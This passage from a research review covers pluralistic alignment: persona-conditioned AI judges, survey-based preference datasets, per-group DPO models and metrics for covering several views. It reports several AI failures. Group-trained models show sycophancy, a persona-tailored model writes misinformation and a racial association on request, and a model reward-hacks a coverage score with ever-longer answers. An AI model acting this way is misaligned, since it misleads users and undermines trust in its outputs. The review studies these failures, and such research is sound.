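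Questions with two options most resemble preference labels. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas of Korean citizens chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. Their answers differed from those of matching groups in a human survey by an average of 29 percentage points. On six of the questions, at least one group of personas was nearly unanimous, while the matching human groups were much more divided.

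Personas still made some overall percentages more accurate. On a question about climate strategy, 70% of people chose the first option. The model chose it 1% of the time without a persona and 97% of the time with full personas. The error fell from 69 points to 27, but the model's answers remained nearly unanimous, this time in favor of the first option. A developer who used these personas to label preference pairs would lose most of the disagreement among people.

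Stereotypes can also influence a choice without being visible in the label. A farmer persona might prefer an answer about spreadsheets because its example uses crop yields, but the dataset would record only the choice. Such errors are easier to find when judges write out their reasoning before choosing, although the reasoning may also introduce more stereotypes.

### Whether simulated members can replace participation

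All these faults concern accuracy, and better models or prompts might reduce them. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) objects that even an accurate simulation would not include the people it imitates. The paper reviews 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, including Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason, eight cited cost, eight greater diversity and six protecting people from harm.

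Agnew and colleagues argue that participation should provide both representation and inclusion. Representation means that the process responds to people's interests, including when those interests change. Inclusion means that people have some power over the process. A human annotator can refuse a task, withdraw data, complain, or report misconduct to a regulator or journalist. A persona does none of this for the group it imitates, so replacing annotators with personas gives the developer more control. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the simulated groups have a history of exclusion from technology, because developers would be responding to that exclusion by substituting personas for the people they left out.

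Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with speaking for others. Some researchers have studied disability by blindfolding sighted people, who do not interact with the world as blind people do. Even well-meaning representatives can pursue different goals from the people they represent. Parents and carers have often spoken for autistic people and favoured medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma.

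How much influence people lose to a persona-conditioned judge depends on what it replaces. Paid annotators who choose between two responses have little influence over what the developer builds, and Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise participation that gives people no real power. If the developer would otherwise use an unconditioned judge, adding a persona takes away nobody's role, but the developer may be tempted to claim that farmers or Black women had a say in the model when none did. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may want to give up their role, but think developers should ask them first.

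A study of AI representatives provides a partial reply. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans help divide a budget among priorities for AI policy. In a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers had recorded their hypotheses in advance, each participant tried three methods in random order:

- **Direct discussion:** The participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing other people.
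- **AI representative:** An agent interviewed the participant, then argued for their views in a discussion with other agents.
- **Single AI:** One model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy without any discussion.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they rated the representative almost as fair as direct discussion, and the difference was not statistically significant.

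Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire completed after each method. Their results imply a smaller share on the other two measures of satisfaction, about 58% when participants compared all three methods at the end and 40% for ratings given during the process. Direct discussion involved only AI agents. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare a representative with a discussion among people.

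About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the system, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". In a separate experiment with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. Participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and by 13.9 after using a representative. A representative can argue for what someone thought before the debate, but that person might have changed their mind if they had been there.

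The results support using AI to represent people who agree to it and explain their views first. Participants generally thought that their agent had represented them accurately, but nobody can make that judgement for an invented farmer. Developers could bring persona-conditioned feedback closer to this arrangement by building personas from interviews with consenting people and asking those people to check a sample of the labels. This would bring back some of the recruitment costs that personas are meant to avoid.

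## Training experiments that keep groups separate

Even an accurate persona label is useful only if a model can learn the preference it records. This is easiest when training identifies whose preferences each label reflects, because labels from different groups then can't cancel each other out. Some researchers train a separate model for each group. Others train one model and give it the rater's background, a description of the user or a few of the user's earlier choices. Several of these experiments use labels based on real survey answers instead of a judge's guesses, which provides a baseline for measuring how much an invented persona adds.

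### Preference pairs built from survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running surveys and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services, because the answers don't show what an assistant should recommend.

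The researchers then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For every respondent and every group of questions, they generated preference pairs in two steps:

1. A language model reads the respondent's demographic profile, the questions and the person's actual answers. It writes five requests for advice, each with a short preferred response that follows from the answers and a short rejected response that argues for something else.
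2. A second prompt expands each response into a full reply without changing its position.

GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each did a randomly assigned share of this work, writing only in English. In one resulting pair, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred response advises against joining and recommends reporting the danger through official channels.

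The paper gives the total as roughly 500,000 pairs, although 2,000 people, 41 groups of questions and five pairs for each would make 410,000.

As in the PERSONA dataset, nobody chooses between the two responses. But here a real person's answer determines which side of the argument the preferred response takes, whereas in PERSONA GPT-4 had to infer this from a profile. The researchers read 50 pairs and judged that 98% followed the respondent's answers. Some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

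They also checked whether the conversion had erased differences between respondents. A classifier picked a person's country out of five correctly 89.4% of the time from the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated pairs, compared with 20% for guessing. Within each country, the spread of differences between people was also close to the original. The pairs therefore kept most of the variety in the survey. They may still misrepresent preferences between responses, which depend on more than a person's opinions.

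### Testing the country models on a different survey

Agarwal and colleagues trained models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. They trained each adapter with DPO, using a β of 0.1 and a single pass through about 18,000 preference pairs from its own country.

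The researchers evaluated the models against GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, to avoid testing them on the survey that had supplied their training data. GLOBE scores each society on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and gender egalitarianism. An existing benchmark provides 100 dilemmas for each dimension. One is whether a company should pay bonuses by merit or equally. GPT-5 Mini scored every answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the scores by dimension. If a model averages 5.2 on assertiveness and the country's GLOBE score is 4.0, the error on that dimension is 1.2. The final measure is the average error across the nine dimensions.

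Training reduced the error in every country, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4–6.3%, and none of these reductions was statistically significant. Even adding the country's nine GLOBE scores to the prompt often did not help. Zhang and colleagues' dataset of human comparisons produced a moderate gain for India and none for Brazil, although it had more training pairs than PLURAL for both countries.

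Results improved on seven of the nine dimensions, got worse on humane orientation, and hardly changed on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that safety training prevented improvement on gender egalitarianism, since matching some countries more closely would require the model to say that men have a stronger claim to jobs. PLURAL includes such views wherever respondents expressed them. The method also worked less well on other models. For Brazil, it reduced the error of two Qwen models by only 6.0% and 6.7%.

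Two features of the test make the results harder to interpret. GLOBE's managers are not a sample of the national population, so a model that matched ordinary Indians perfectly could still score badly. GPT-5 Mini also scored the answers after writing about a third of the training pairs. Its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but one was a newer OpenAI model and the other was from the same family as another model that wrote pairs.

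In a blind test, 176 people also compared the models' responses. Each saw ten dilemmas with two responses and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. Of these evaluators, 104 compared the trained model with the untrained one. The estimated probability of choosing the trained model was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The other 72 compared the same trained model with one trained on Zhang and colleagues' data. They clearly favored the first model in India (0.62) but not in Brazil (0.52).

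These 36 dilemmas were the ones on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary ones. The evaluators were mostly young men in India and Brazil. More importantly, a caricature could do well on this question, because an exaggerated national trait is easy to recognise as typical. The evaluators also said which response better matched their own values, but the paper omits those answers because the sample was too small to represent a country.

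### Survey answers compared with Persona Hub

For India, Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the survey was necessary. They searched Persona Hub, the collection of personas inferred from web pages, for entries containing "india" and found about 1,300. The same language models then wrote preference pairs for these personas in the same two steps. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained one model on about 5,000 of these pairs and another on 5,000 pairs from PLURAL.

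| Training data | Average error for India | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| Persona Hub, 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all pairs for India | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, the survey-based pairs reduced the error by more than twice as much as the pairs from invented personas. This is the most direct evidence so far on what invented personas contribute to training, and it suggests that they help, but much less than real answers do.

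The comparison has weaknesses, most of which favour the survey. Persona Hub describes people mainly by occupation and interests, so its pairs may have dealt with values less often than PLURAL's, which all began with a question about values. A search for "india" could pick up people from Indiana and American Indians. A stricter control would give the model the same respondents and survey questions but hide the answers, so the model would have to guess them, as a persona-conditioned judge does. Any remaining advantage for PLURAL would come from the answers. The experiment also covers only one country.

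### How different the country models became

The trained models were much more alike than the countries. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries differ by an average of 0.494 between pairs, using the same measure as the errors above. The DPO models differed by an average of 0.089 between pairs, so they kept about 18% of the real variation.

These figures also limit how much of the improvement can be specific to a country. The Indian model is 0.943 away from India's profile. If another country's model is the average distance of 0.089 from the Indian one, it can be at most 1.032 away from India's profile, still 21% better than the untrained model. Training on that country's pairs would have produced at least three quarters of India's improvement. The shared part may reflect values that the five countries have in common, or just a change in how the model answers dilemmas. The human comparisons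 can't settle this, because no evaluator saw another country's model beside their own.

The Indian model's remaining error is also nearly twice the typical distance between two countries. Some of it may arise because GPT-5 Mini used the seven-point scale differently when scoring written advice than the managers did when answering a questionnaire. If so, a model could reduce its error by giving less extreme advice, without learning anything about India.

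Agarwal and colleagues then replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on only the preferred response in each pair. The models kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The pairs therefore contain more information about national differences than DPO extracted from them.

DPO tends to concentrate on majorities, which could explain part of the loss. If 60% of people in one country and 75% in another favour the same answer, both models may give it nearly every time. But the second pass added more variation (7 percentage points) than the change of method did (5 points), so the models may also have had too little training to move far from their shared starting point, and even the best result lost 70% of the variation.

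### Separate models for 13 American groups

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing check by testing whether a group's model matches that group better than another group's model does. The study covered 13 groups of Americans, each defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. The researchers rewrote Pew survey questions from OpinionQA as requests to an assistant and generated replies that each argued for one answer. In every preference pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one.

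The experiments used adapters trained with DPO or supervised fine-tuning for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and also tested a one-line persona in the prompt of the untrained model. The table shows how often a model's top answer matched a given group's most common answer, on held-out questions where the most common answer differed between groups.

| Method | Model for that group | Model for another group |
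|---|---|---|
| No training or persona | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Persona in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO made each model better at its own group's answers and slightly worse at other groups' answers, so each model had learned something specific to its group. The persona had very little effect, which is a bad sign for persona-conditioned judges of this size. But the comparison favors DPO, because the persona is a single label and each adapter learned from at least 13,500 pairs.

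DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in Zhao and colleagues' study but preserved less variation in PLURAL. The studies measure different things. Zhao and colleagues count only whether the top answer is right, which doesn't penalize a method for concentrating on one answer. They also trained only on questions where the most common answer differed between the groups compared. The reply preferred in the Democrats' pair was often the one rejected in the Republicans' pair, and training on such pairs pushes the two models apart. PLURAL's pairs include many questions on which countries mostly agree, and these push all the models in the same direction. A developer who wants distinct models may therefore do better by selecting questions on which the groups disagree, at the risk of exaggerating how much they disagree overall.

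Groups with equal amounts of data improved by different amounts. The untrained models matched Democrats' answers better than Republicans', and training roughly doubled the gap. The untrained models also matched men's answers slightly better than women's, but the women's models gained about three times as much as the men's and overtook them. Zhao and colleagues don't treat this as proof of unfairness, since some groups' answers may be less consistent or further from the model's starting point.

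Training also changed behaviour unrelated to the survey questions. The researchers gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where readers had decided that they had. None of the posts gave strong clues to the poster's group. Models trained on Republican answers affirmed the posters less than the untrained models did in all four cases, while those trained on Democratic answers affirmed them more in three of the four. The Democratic models were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it.

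Zhao and colleagues warn that the models may have picked up moral views and applied them when judging the authors, so the result may not mean that one party's model is more sycophantic. For instance, a model trained on one group's opinions about family duties would judge a family quarrel differently. The researchers trained each adapter only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also suggest a control with randomly assembled groups, which would show whether the changes depend on the group or on other features of its data, such as how much its members disagree.

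### Adding synthetic ratings to human ones

One model can also serve many groups if it knows who is rating, as DEM-MoE, the model designed by Xu and colleagues, does. It predicts ratings instead of writing replies, so it resembles a reward model more than an assistant. Its input x combines numerical representations of the text, the individual rater and the rater's demographic traits. A small network called a gate then gives a weight p to each of several "experts", which are parts of the model that can specialise in different patterns of rating. The model uses only the two or three experts with the highest weights:

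h = Σ pⱼ fⱼ(x)

Here fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and a final layer turns h into a rating. There are as many experts as demographic groups, but the model has to learn which expert suits each person. Extra terms in the training objective discourage it from sending everyone to the same expert and encourage the experts to differ.

When trained on human ratings alone, DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on toxic comments, the largest dataset. It did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on chatbot safety, where demographics predicted ratings least well.

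Xu and colleagues then added ratings from persona-conditioned judges, choosing the personas in two ways. The random method drew them from the demographic combinations in the real data. It added half as many synthetic ratings as human ones, an equal number, or enough to give every text the same total. The curated method grouped real raters by their demographics and rating habits. For each text, it took half the personas from typical members of one group and half from the groups least like that group, to ensure that different views appeared.

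They also tried three ways of combining the two kinds of ratings:

- **In sequence:** The model trains on synthetic ratings first and human ratings afterwards.
- **Unweighted:** It trains on both together and treats them alike.
- **Weighted:** It trains on both, but each synthetic rating counts in proportion to A / (T × P).

In the weighted version, A is higher when the judge's ratings are close to those of real people with the persona's traits. T is the typical error for the persona's cluster of similar people, and P is that cluster's share of the data. A persona from a cluster of 5% of raters counts four times as much as an equally accurate persona from a cluster of 20%. This gives rare groups more influence, but their errors are the hardest to estimate because there are few real ratings to compare with.

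No combination of synthetic and human ratings helped on every task. Mixing them, with or without weights, reduced the error on offensive comments and chatbot safety, where human raters disagreed a lot. Polite emails left little room for improvement, although the weighted mixture with curated personas had the lowest error. Synthetic ratings didn't help on conversations between doctors and patients, and the curated personas did worst. These ratings depend heavily on a person's experience of medical care, which a demographic profile doesn't contain.

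Xu and colleagues were surprised that random personas helped more than curated ones on offensiveness and safety, and they did not test why. One possible reason is that the curated method takes half its personas from unusual raters, which may add more disagreement than real raters show. Another is that the method selects raters partly for their rating habits, but the judge is given only their demographics and so can't reproduce those habits.

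The personas may also have hardly mattered. Each synthetic rating gives the model another opinion about the text, which could help even if it revealed nothing about the group. The improvement on chatbot safety fits this explanation, because that dataset had the weakest link between demographics and ratings. Adding the same number of ratings from a judge given no persona would test it. Until someone runs that test, the result is better evidence that extra AI labels help than that personas do.

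### From synthetic users to real ones

A model can also learn to infer what a user wants from a few choices. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on many synthetic users. In each training example, the model sees several of one user's choices, then a new question with two responses, and is rewarded for favouring the response that user prefers. After seeing enough users, the model should adapt to a new one without further training.

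The main dataset has 1,500 personas, which began as combinations of age, gender and location. These short descriptions left many choices open, so a judge might prefer a vegan recipe for a persona in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When the description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the persona to justify that choice. This made the labels more consistent, reducing the average uncertainty from the equivalent of a 66/34 split between the two responses to about 97/3.

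Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices also make the personas less stereotyped, since a persona can acquire tastes the model would not have guessed from age or gender. This is plausible, but it means the personas can't be claimed to represent real people faithfully. The added tastes don't describe any particular group, and real people may not have the personas' near-perfect consistency.

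In 82.6% of comparisons, an AI judge rated the trained model's responses as better suited to new synthetic users than the original model's. Having the model first write a description of the user raised this to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% achieved by giving the original model the persona itself. But ordinary preference training on the same data, without any information about the user, reached 72.4%, which means that much of the improvement over the original model did not come from personalization.

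The researchers also recruited 50 people, balanced by gender and continent. Each person first chose between responses to nine questions, and the model used these choices as examples. They then compared two new responses to each of 11 other questions. They preferred the personalised response to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to a supervised fine-tuned model's 72.3% of the time, where that model was trained on the same dataset. These results show that training on synthetic users can produce a model that real people prefer, which few studies of persona data have tested.

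The human study doesn't show how much the personalisation contributed, because it left out the model with ordinary preference training, which was the strongest unpersonalised competitor on synthetic users. Showing participants a response tailored to somebody else would also have helped isolate its effect. The study doesn't cover contested opinions either. Singh and colleagues deliberately kept to topics such as travel and recipes, where reinforcing a user's existing tastes would do little harm.

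### Personas inferred from existing pairs

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* uses a training method called persona tailoring, which relies on personas inferred from existing preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model receives a question and the persona inferred from the chosen response, and learns through DPO to favour that response. The personas describe needs and interests, and the researchers avoided traits such as race.

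A model that has never trained with personas may still follow one in its prompt, so the researchers gave both models the same personas when testing them. On average across the tests, an AI judge considered the persona-trained model's answer better tailored in 43.4% of cases and worse in 29.3%, with ties in the rest. The advantage was larger for personas inferred from rejected responses, which describe less common tastes. Ordinary training seems to teach a model majority tastes so thoroughly that it follows unusual requests less well. On one dataset, however, the persona-trained model did worse than the ordinary one when both were given personas inferred from chosen responses.

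Ten computer science students then wrote their own personas for 12 requests and rated both models' answers. They found the persona-trained model's answers significantly better tailored and about equally good at answering the question. The group was small, but the students were judging answers against their own stated wishes, so they didn't have to guess what someone else would want.

The same training made the model too obedient. When the persona was a liar who wanted to mislead others, the model wrote that global warming was slowing. When the persona was "a black male" and the task was to help him remember the word "venality", it suggested thinking of dishonesty and "black snake charmers". The model produced this racial association even though race had been removed from the training personas.

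### Whether neutral preferences carry opinions with them

Training on a group's labels might also teach a model the group's views on topics that the training questions didn't cover. For example, the model could link liking a certain style of answer about cooking to a set of political opinions. If so, a developer could change a model's politics by training it on one country's preferences about everyday matters.

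A small experiment with PRISM data found no reliable sign that DPO on one country's preference pairs moves a model's answers to international opinion surveys closer to that country's. It used about 600 pairs each from participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, taken only from conversations that had no instruction to discuss values or controversial topics. The American and British models had small advantages in matching their own countries' answers, and the Chilean and Mexican models had small disadvantages, but all four differences could have been due to chance. The models' writing styles were also hard to tell apart. A classifier separating the American model's output from the British model's was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

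This is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist, because the model had only 500 million parameters and the datasets were small. But it fits the results from survey-based training, in which group opinions appeared after the model trained on thousands of explicit arguments about values.

### What separate training can achieve

These experiments concern steerable pluralism, a model's ability to take a requested view. A developer can train a model to move towards the views of a named group or an individual user when the data contain that group's answers or that user's choices. Training on guesses generated with a persona can also move a model in the right direction, but the comparison for India suggests a smaller shift.

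The tests leave gaps even for this purpose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing on questions, groups and combinations of traits absent from training, and checking that a group's model doesn't strengthen stereotypes or misstate the disagreement within the group. Zhao and colleagues held out questions, and Singh and colleagues held out synthetic users. Each country model was tested on new questions from a different survey, but only for the country it had trained on.

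A model that accurately reproduces a group's majority opinion can still leave out the group's other opinions. Zhao and colleagues remove disagreement within each group before training by making every pair favour the most common answer, and they don't claim to reproduce that disagreement. PLURAL keeps the disagreement in its data, but its main test compares average scores, which can match even if the model's answers are all the same. Neither result shows that a model gives opinions in the proportions in which people hold them, or that it presents several views to a user who hasn't asked for a particular one.

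## Training experiments with one model for everyone

Most people who ask an assistant about a fuel tax don't say which group they belong to or whose view they want, so the answer they get depends on the range of views that a single shared model offers. Proponents of pooled persona labels hope that training on these labels will widen that range, but few training experiments have measured it.

### Coverage and validity

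Wu and Bodhwani define two scores for an answer that presents several views:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

A view counts as supported if people hold it or regard it as defensible. Suppose a survey finds four such views on the fuel tax: introduce it, reject it, introduce it with a rural rebate, or pay for the buses some other way. Two models then answer the question:

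| | Views given | Supported views given | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| Answer B | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

Answer B includes six views that nobody holds, such as taxing only the owners of red cars. It still has the higher coverage score, so a developer who rewarded coverage alone would teach the model to list as many views as it could generate. Rewarding validity alone would have the opposite effect, because an answer with one safe opinion scores 100%.

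Both scores depend on the list of supported views, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers record who proposed each view and who judged it defensible, and that they count paraphrases of a view only once. Coverage gives a view held by 2% of people the same weight as one held by 60%. That suits Overton pluralism, but coverage can't measure whether a model matches the spread of opinion.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared many outputs from each of five open models with people's responses to creative tasks, such as thinking of new uses for common objects, in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They counted a person's response as covered if at least one of a model's outputs was close to it in meaning. On the object task, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage from 21% to 50%, but the share of outputs that resembled any human response fell from 97% to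 92%.

A second group of people, who gave as many responses as the models, covered 89% of the first group's responses. That is a fairer standard for the models than 100%, because no group of people thinks of everything. The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses, and each additional model added less when several were combined. A model could miss minority views in the same way, although this evidence is about creative ideas rather than opinions.

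### OvertonBench

OvertonBench measures how many of the public's views a single answer covers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes a version with 60 questions on social and political topics. For each question, the benchmark groups people by opinion. A group counts as covered if its members rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 for representing their view, and the score is the share of groups covered. In the automated version, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaces the human raters.

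This score measures only coverage, so adding views that nobody holds doesn't directly lower it. It also treats the public as one population. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani surveyed up to October 2026, only four met their criteria for research on Overton pluralism, and none of the four evaluated it separately by country or demographic group. A model could therefore score well on average while regularly leaving out views found mainly among, say, rural voters.

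### Personas that adjust an estimated distribution

An early method for training one shared model with persona feedback is distributional preference reward modelling, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, introduced. It sorts opinions of a response into six categories, each with a fixed value:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
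| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Adequate but of little value | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

The method has four steps:

1. A commercial language model estimates what share of people would put the response in each category.
2. The same model plays personas that each choose one category. They include a strict 60-year-old scientist, a friendly kindergarten teacher, an aggressive politician, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist.
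3. Each choice updates the estimate as if one more person had joined the group.
4. A reward model learns to predict the final shares.

The update in the third step is

new share = (old share × n + vote) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of people the estimate already stands for, and the vote is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. Suppose the first estimate stands for nine people, of whom 80% find a response helpful, 20% find it adequate, and all find it harmless. If the scientist calls it harmless but not helpful, the shares become 72% helpful, 18% adequate and 10% not helpful.

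To train the language model, the method calculates a reward by multiplying each predicted share by its category's value and adding up the results. The scientist's vote lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.71. Combining the shares into one number also removes the disagreement that the earlier steps recorded, and it favours adequate responses over divisive ones. A response that everybody finds adequate earns 0.5, while one that half of people find helpful and half find unhelpful earns 0.

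Li and colleagues built their training data from 12,000 pairs of responses in a public Anthropic dataset and trained three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared five versions of one of these models, Llama 2, on prompts from a different dataset. Human evaluators chose the best version of the new method 29.7% of the time and a model trained with an ordinary reward model 17.0% of the time. Random choices would give each version 20%. Judges playing the same kinds of persona as in training also preferred the new method.

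These results show that people and personas liked the answers, but the study did not measure the range of views in them. In another test, the new reward model predicted that more people would find the trained models' answers helpful and harmless. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the models were trained to raise that reward model's score. Li and colleagues didn't train a version on the first estimates alone, so how much the personas contributed is unknown.

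### What human ratings show about the training step

Experiments with human ratings can separate the effects of training from a judge's mistakes about people. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values*, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, found that raters gave the same response different scores in about 85% of cases. They then trained seven models on these ratings with DPO, handling the disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the results:

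| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data may explain part of the effect, since the raters fully agreed on only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per response. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects how strongly the minority objected.

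The result is a good reason not to reduce persona labels to a majority vote. But a larger drop in toxicity means only that the models moved further in one direction. The test couldn't have detected a wider range of views, because each model gave only its most probable answer to each prompt.

The rating scale also affected the results. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to agree or disagree and dropped the neutral ones. A persona-conditioned judge that outputs only "A" or "B" also discards how strong a preference is.

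To study the effect of the annotator group, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 0.046. The emotional awareness scores reflect how GPT-4o mini rates that quality, so a lower score may only mean that a group understands it differently.

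Replacing individual ratings with a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Changing how the labels are combined could therefore affect the model more than carefully selecting personas.

The training algorithm also had a large effect. The researchers compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When they trained for both lower toxicity and better emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. DPO's advantage may not hold for other goals, since Fu and colleagues successfully used GRPO to increase the number of viewpoints in an answer.

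### Candidate responses that are too similar

The earlier example of the grieving user showed that accurate labels teach a model little when all the candidate responses express the same values. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries before collecting the Community Alignment dataset. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests, including some written to reflect opposing values, such as secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

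People in every country differed widely, but the 21 language models tested varied little. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and the models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values, so a person who wants a traditional answer usually has none to choose.

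Zhang and colleagues then tested how this affects training. They used PRISM prompts with three sets of candidate responses: samples from one Llama model, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and responses from one Llama model asked for four answers representing "diverse values". They call the last approach negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely. Negatively correlated sampling raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% and the share with a survival response to 53%.

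A GPT-4o judge labelled all three sets, choosing the response closer to a value that the researchers specified. The researchers then trained separate models for each value and had the same judge compare them with the original models. Models trained on either of the first two sets won only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on the more varied candidates in the third set won about 70–90% of the time. Drawing responses from 21 models helped less than asking one model for varied responses.

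The same judge labelled the data and evaluated the models, so the win rates don't measure how people would rate the models. Comparing the candidate sets is still informative because the judge and its instructions stayed the same.

The finding applies to persona judges because the labels came from a model instructed to prefer one side. That instruction was much clearer than a demographic profile, yet training still failed when the responses were too similar. Adding personas or making them more accurate can't fix this, because they only judge the responses they are given.

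More varied candidates solve only part of the problem for a shared model. The experiment trained a separate model for each value, so it didn't pool opposing labels. Pooling them can still make the majority's answer dominate, as the earlier calculation showed. A developer who wants Overton pluralism would also need candidates that each present several views, and partisan personas may still reject those answers.

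### Training for several views in one answer

Fu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by rewarding the range of views directly. They started from a dataset of social situations with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. After removing near-duplicates, they had the model add perspectives until each situation had at least five.

The trained model lists its perspectives and then summarises them in ordinary prose. The reward has three parts:

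- **Coverage:** The share of the reference perspectives that appear in the list, worth up to 1.5.
- **Uniqueness:** The share of the listed perspectives that remain after merging similar ones, worth up to 0.3.
- **Format:** Following the required layout, worth up to 0.2.

A small model matches the listed perspectives with the reference ones by similarity in meaning. Each perspective can be matched only once, because otherwise a single vague sentence could count as several views. Without this rule, the trained model's score on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

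The table compares Qwen3 8B with larger systems. The first score measures how strongly an answer implies the reference perspectives, on a scale of 0 to 100. Modular Pluralism combines the output of several community models into one answer.

| System | Reference perspectives | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B after training, not asked for several views | 47.2 | 0.428 |
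| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

This is the best evidence that training can make a model offer more views to people who haven't asked for them. The trained model didn't need a special prompt, and it also improved on questions from a different source, though by 27% compared with 73% on the researchers' own test. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only an instruction, so a developer with a strong model should try prompting it for several views before training it to give them.

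The reward doesn't include validity. Without the uniqueness part, the model wrote longer and longer answers with hardly any gain in coverage, which Fu and colleagues describe as reward hacking. Adding the uniqueness part stopped this growth, but it penalises only repetition, so the ten-view answer about the fuel tax would earn full marks for coverage and uniqueness despite its six invented views. The main tests don't measure validity either, so some of the additional perspectives may be ones nobody holds.

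The training also didn't use persona-conditioned judges. A developer could have personas propose the reference perspectives, which would be more useful than having them choose between two one-sided answers. People would still need to confirm that they hold those views, or the model would learn the personas' stereotypes from the reward.

### Training a model to match a range of answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) aims instead to make a model's answers vary across repeated runs as much as the real answers do. It uses more than 90 tasks collected from over 40 sources. Some involve differences between people, such as survey answers, and others have many interchangeable answers, such as poems in a given form. Each training example is a task description followed by several answers in random order.

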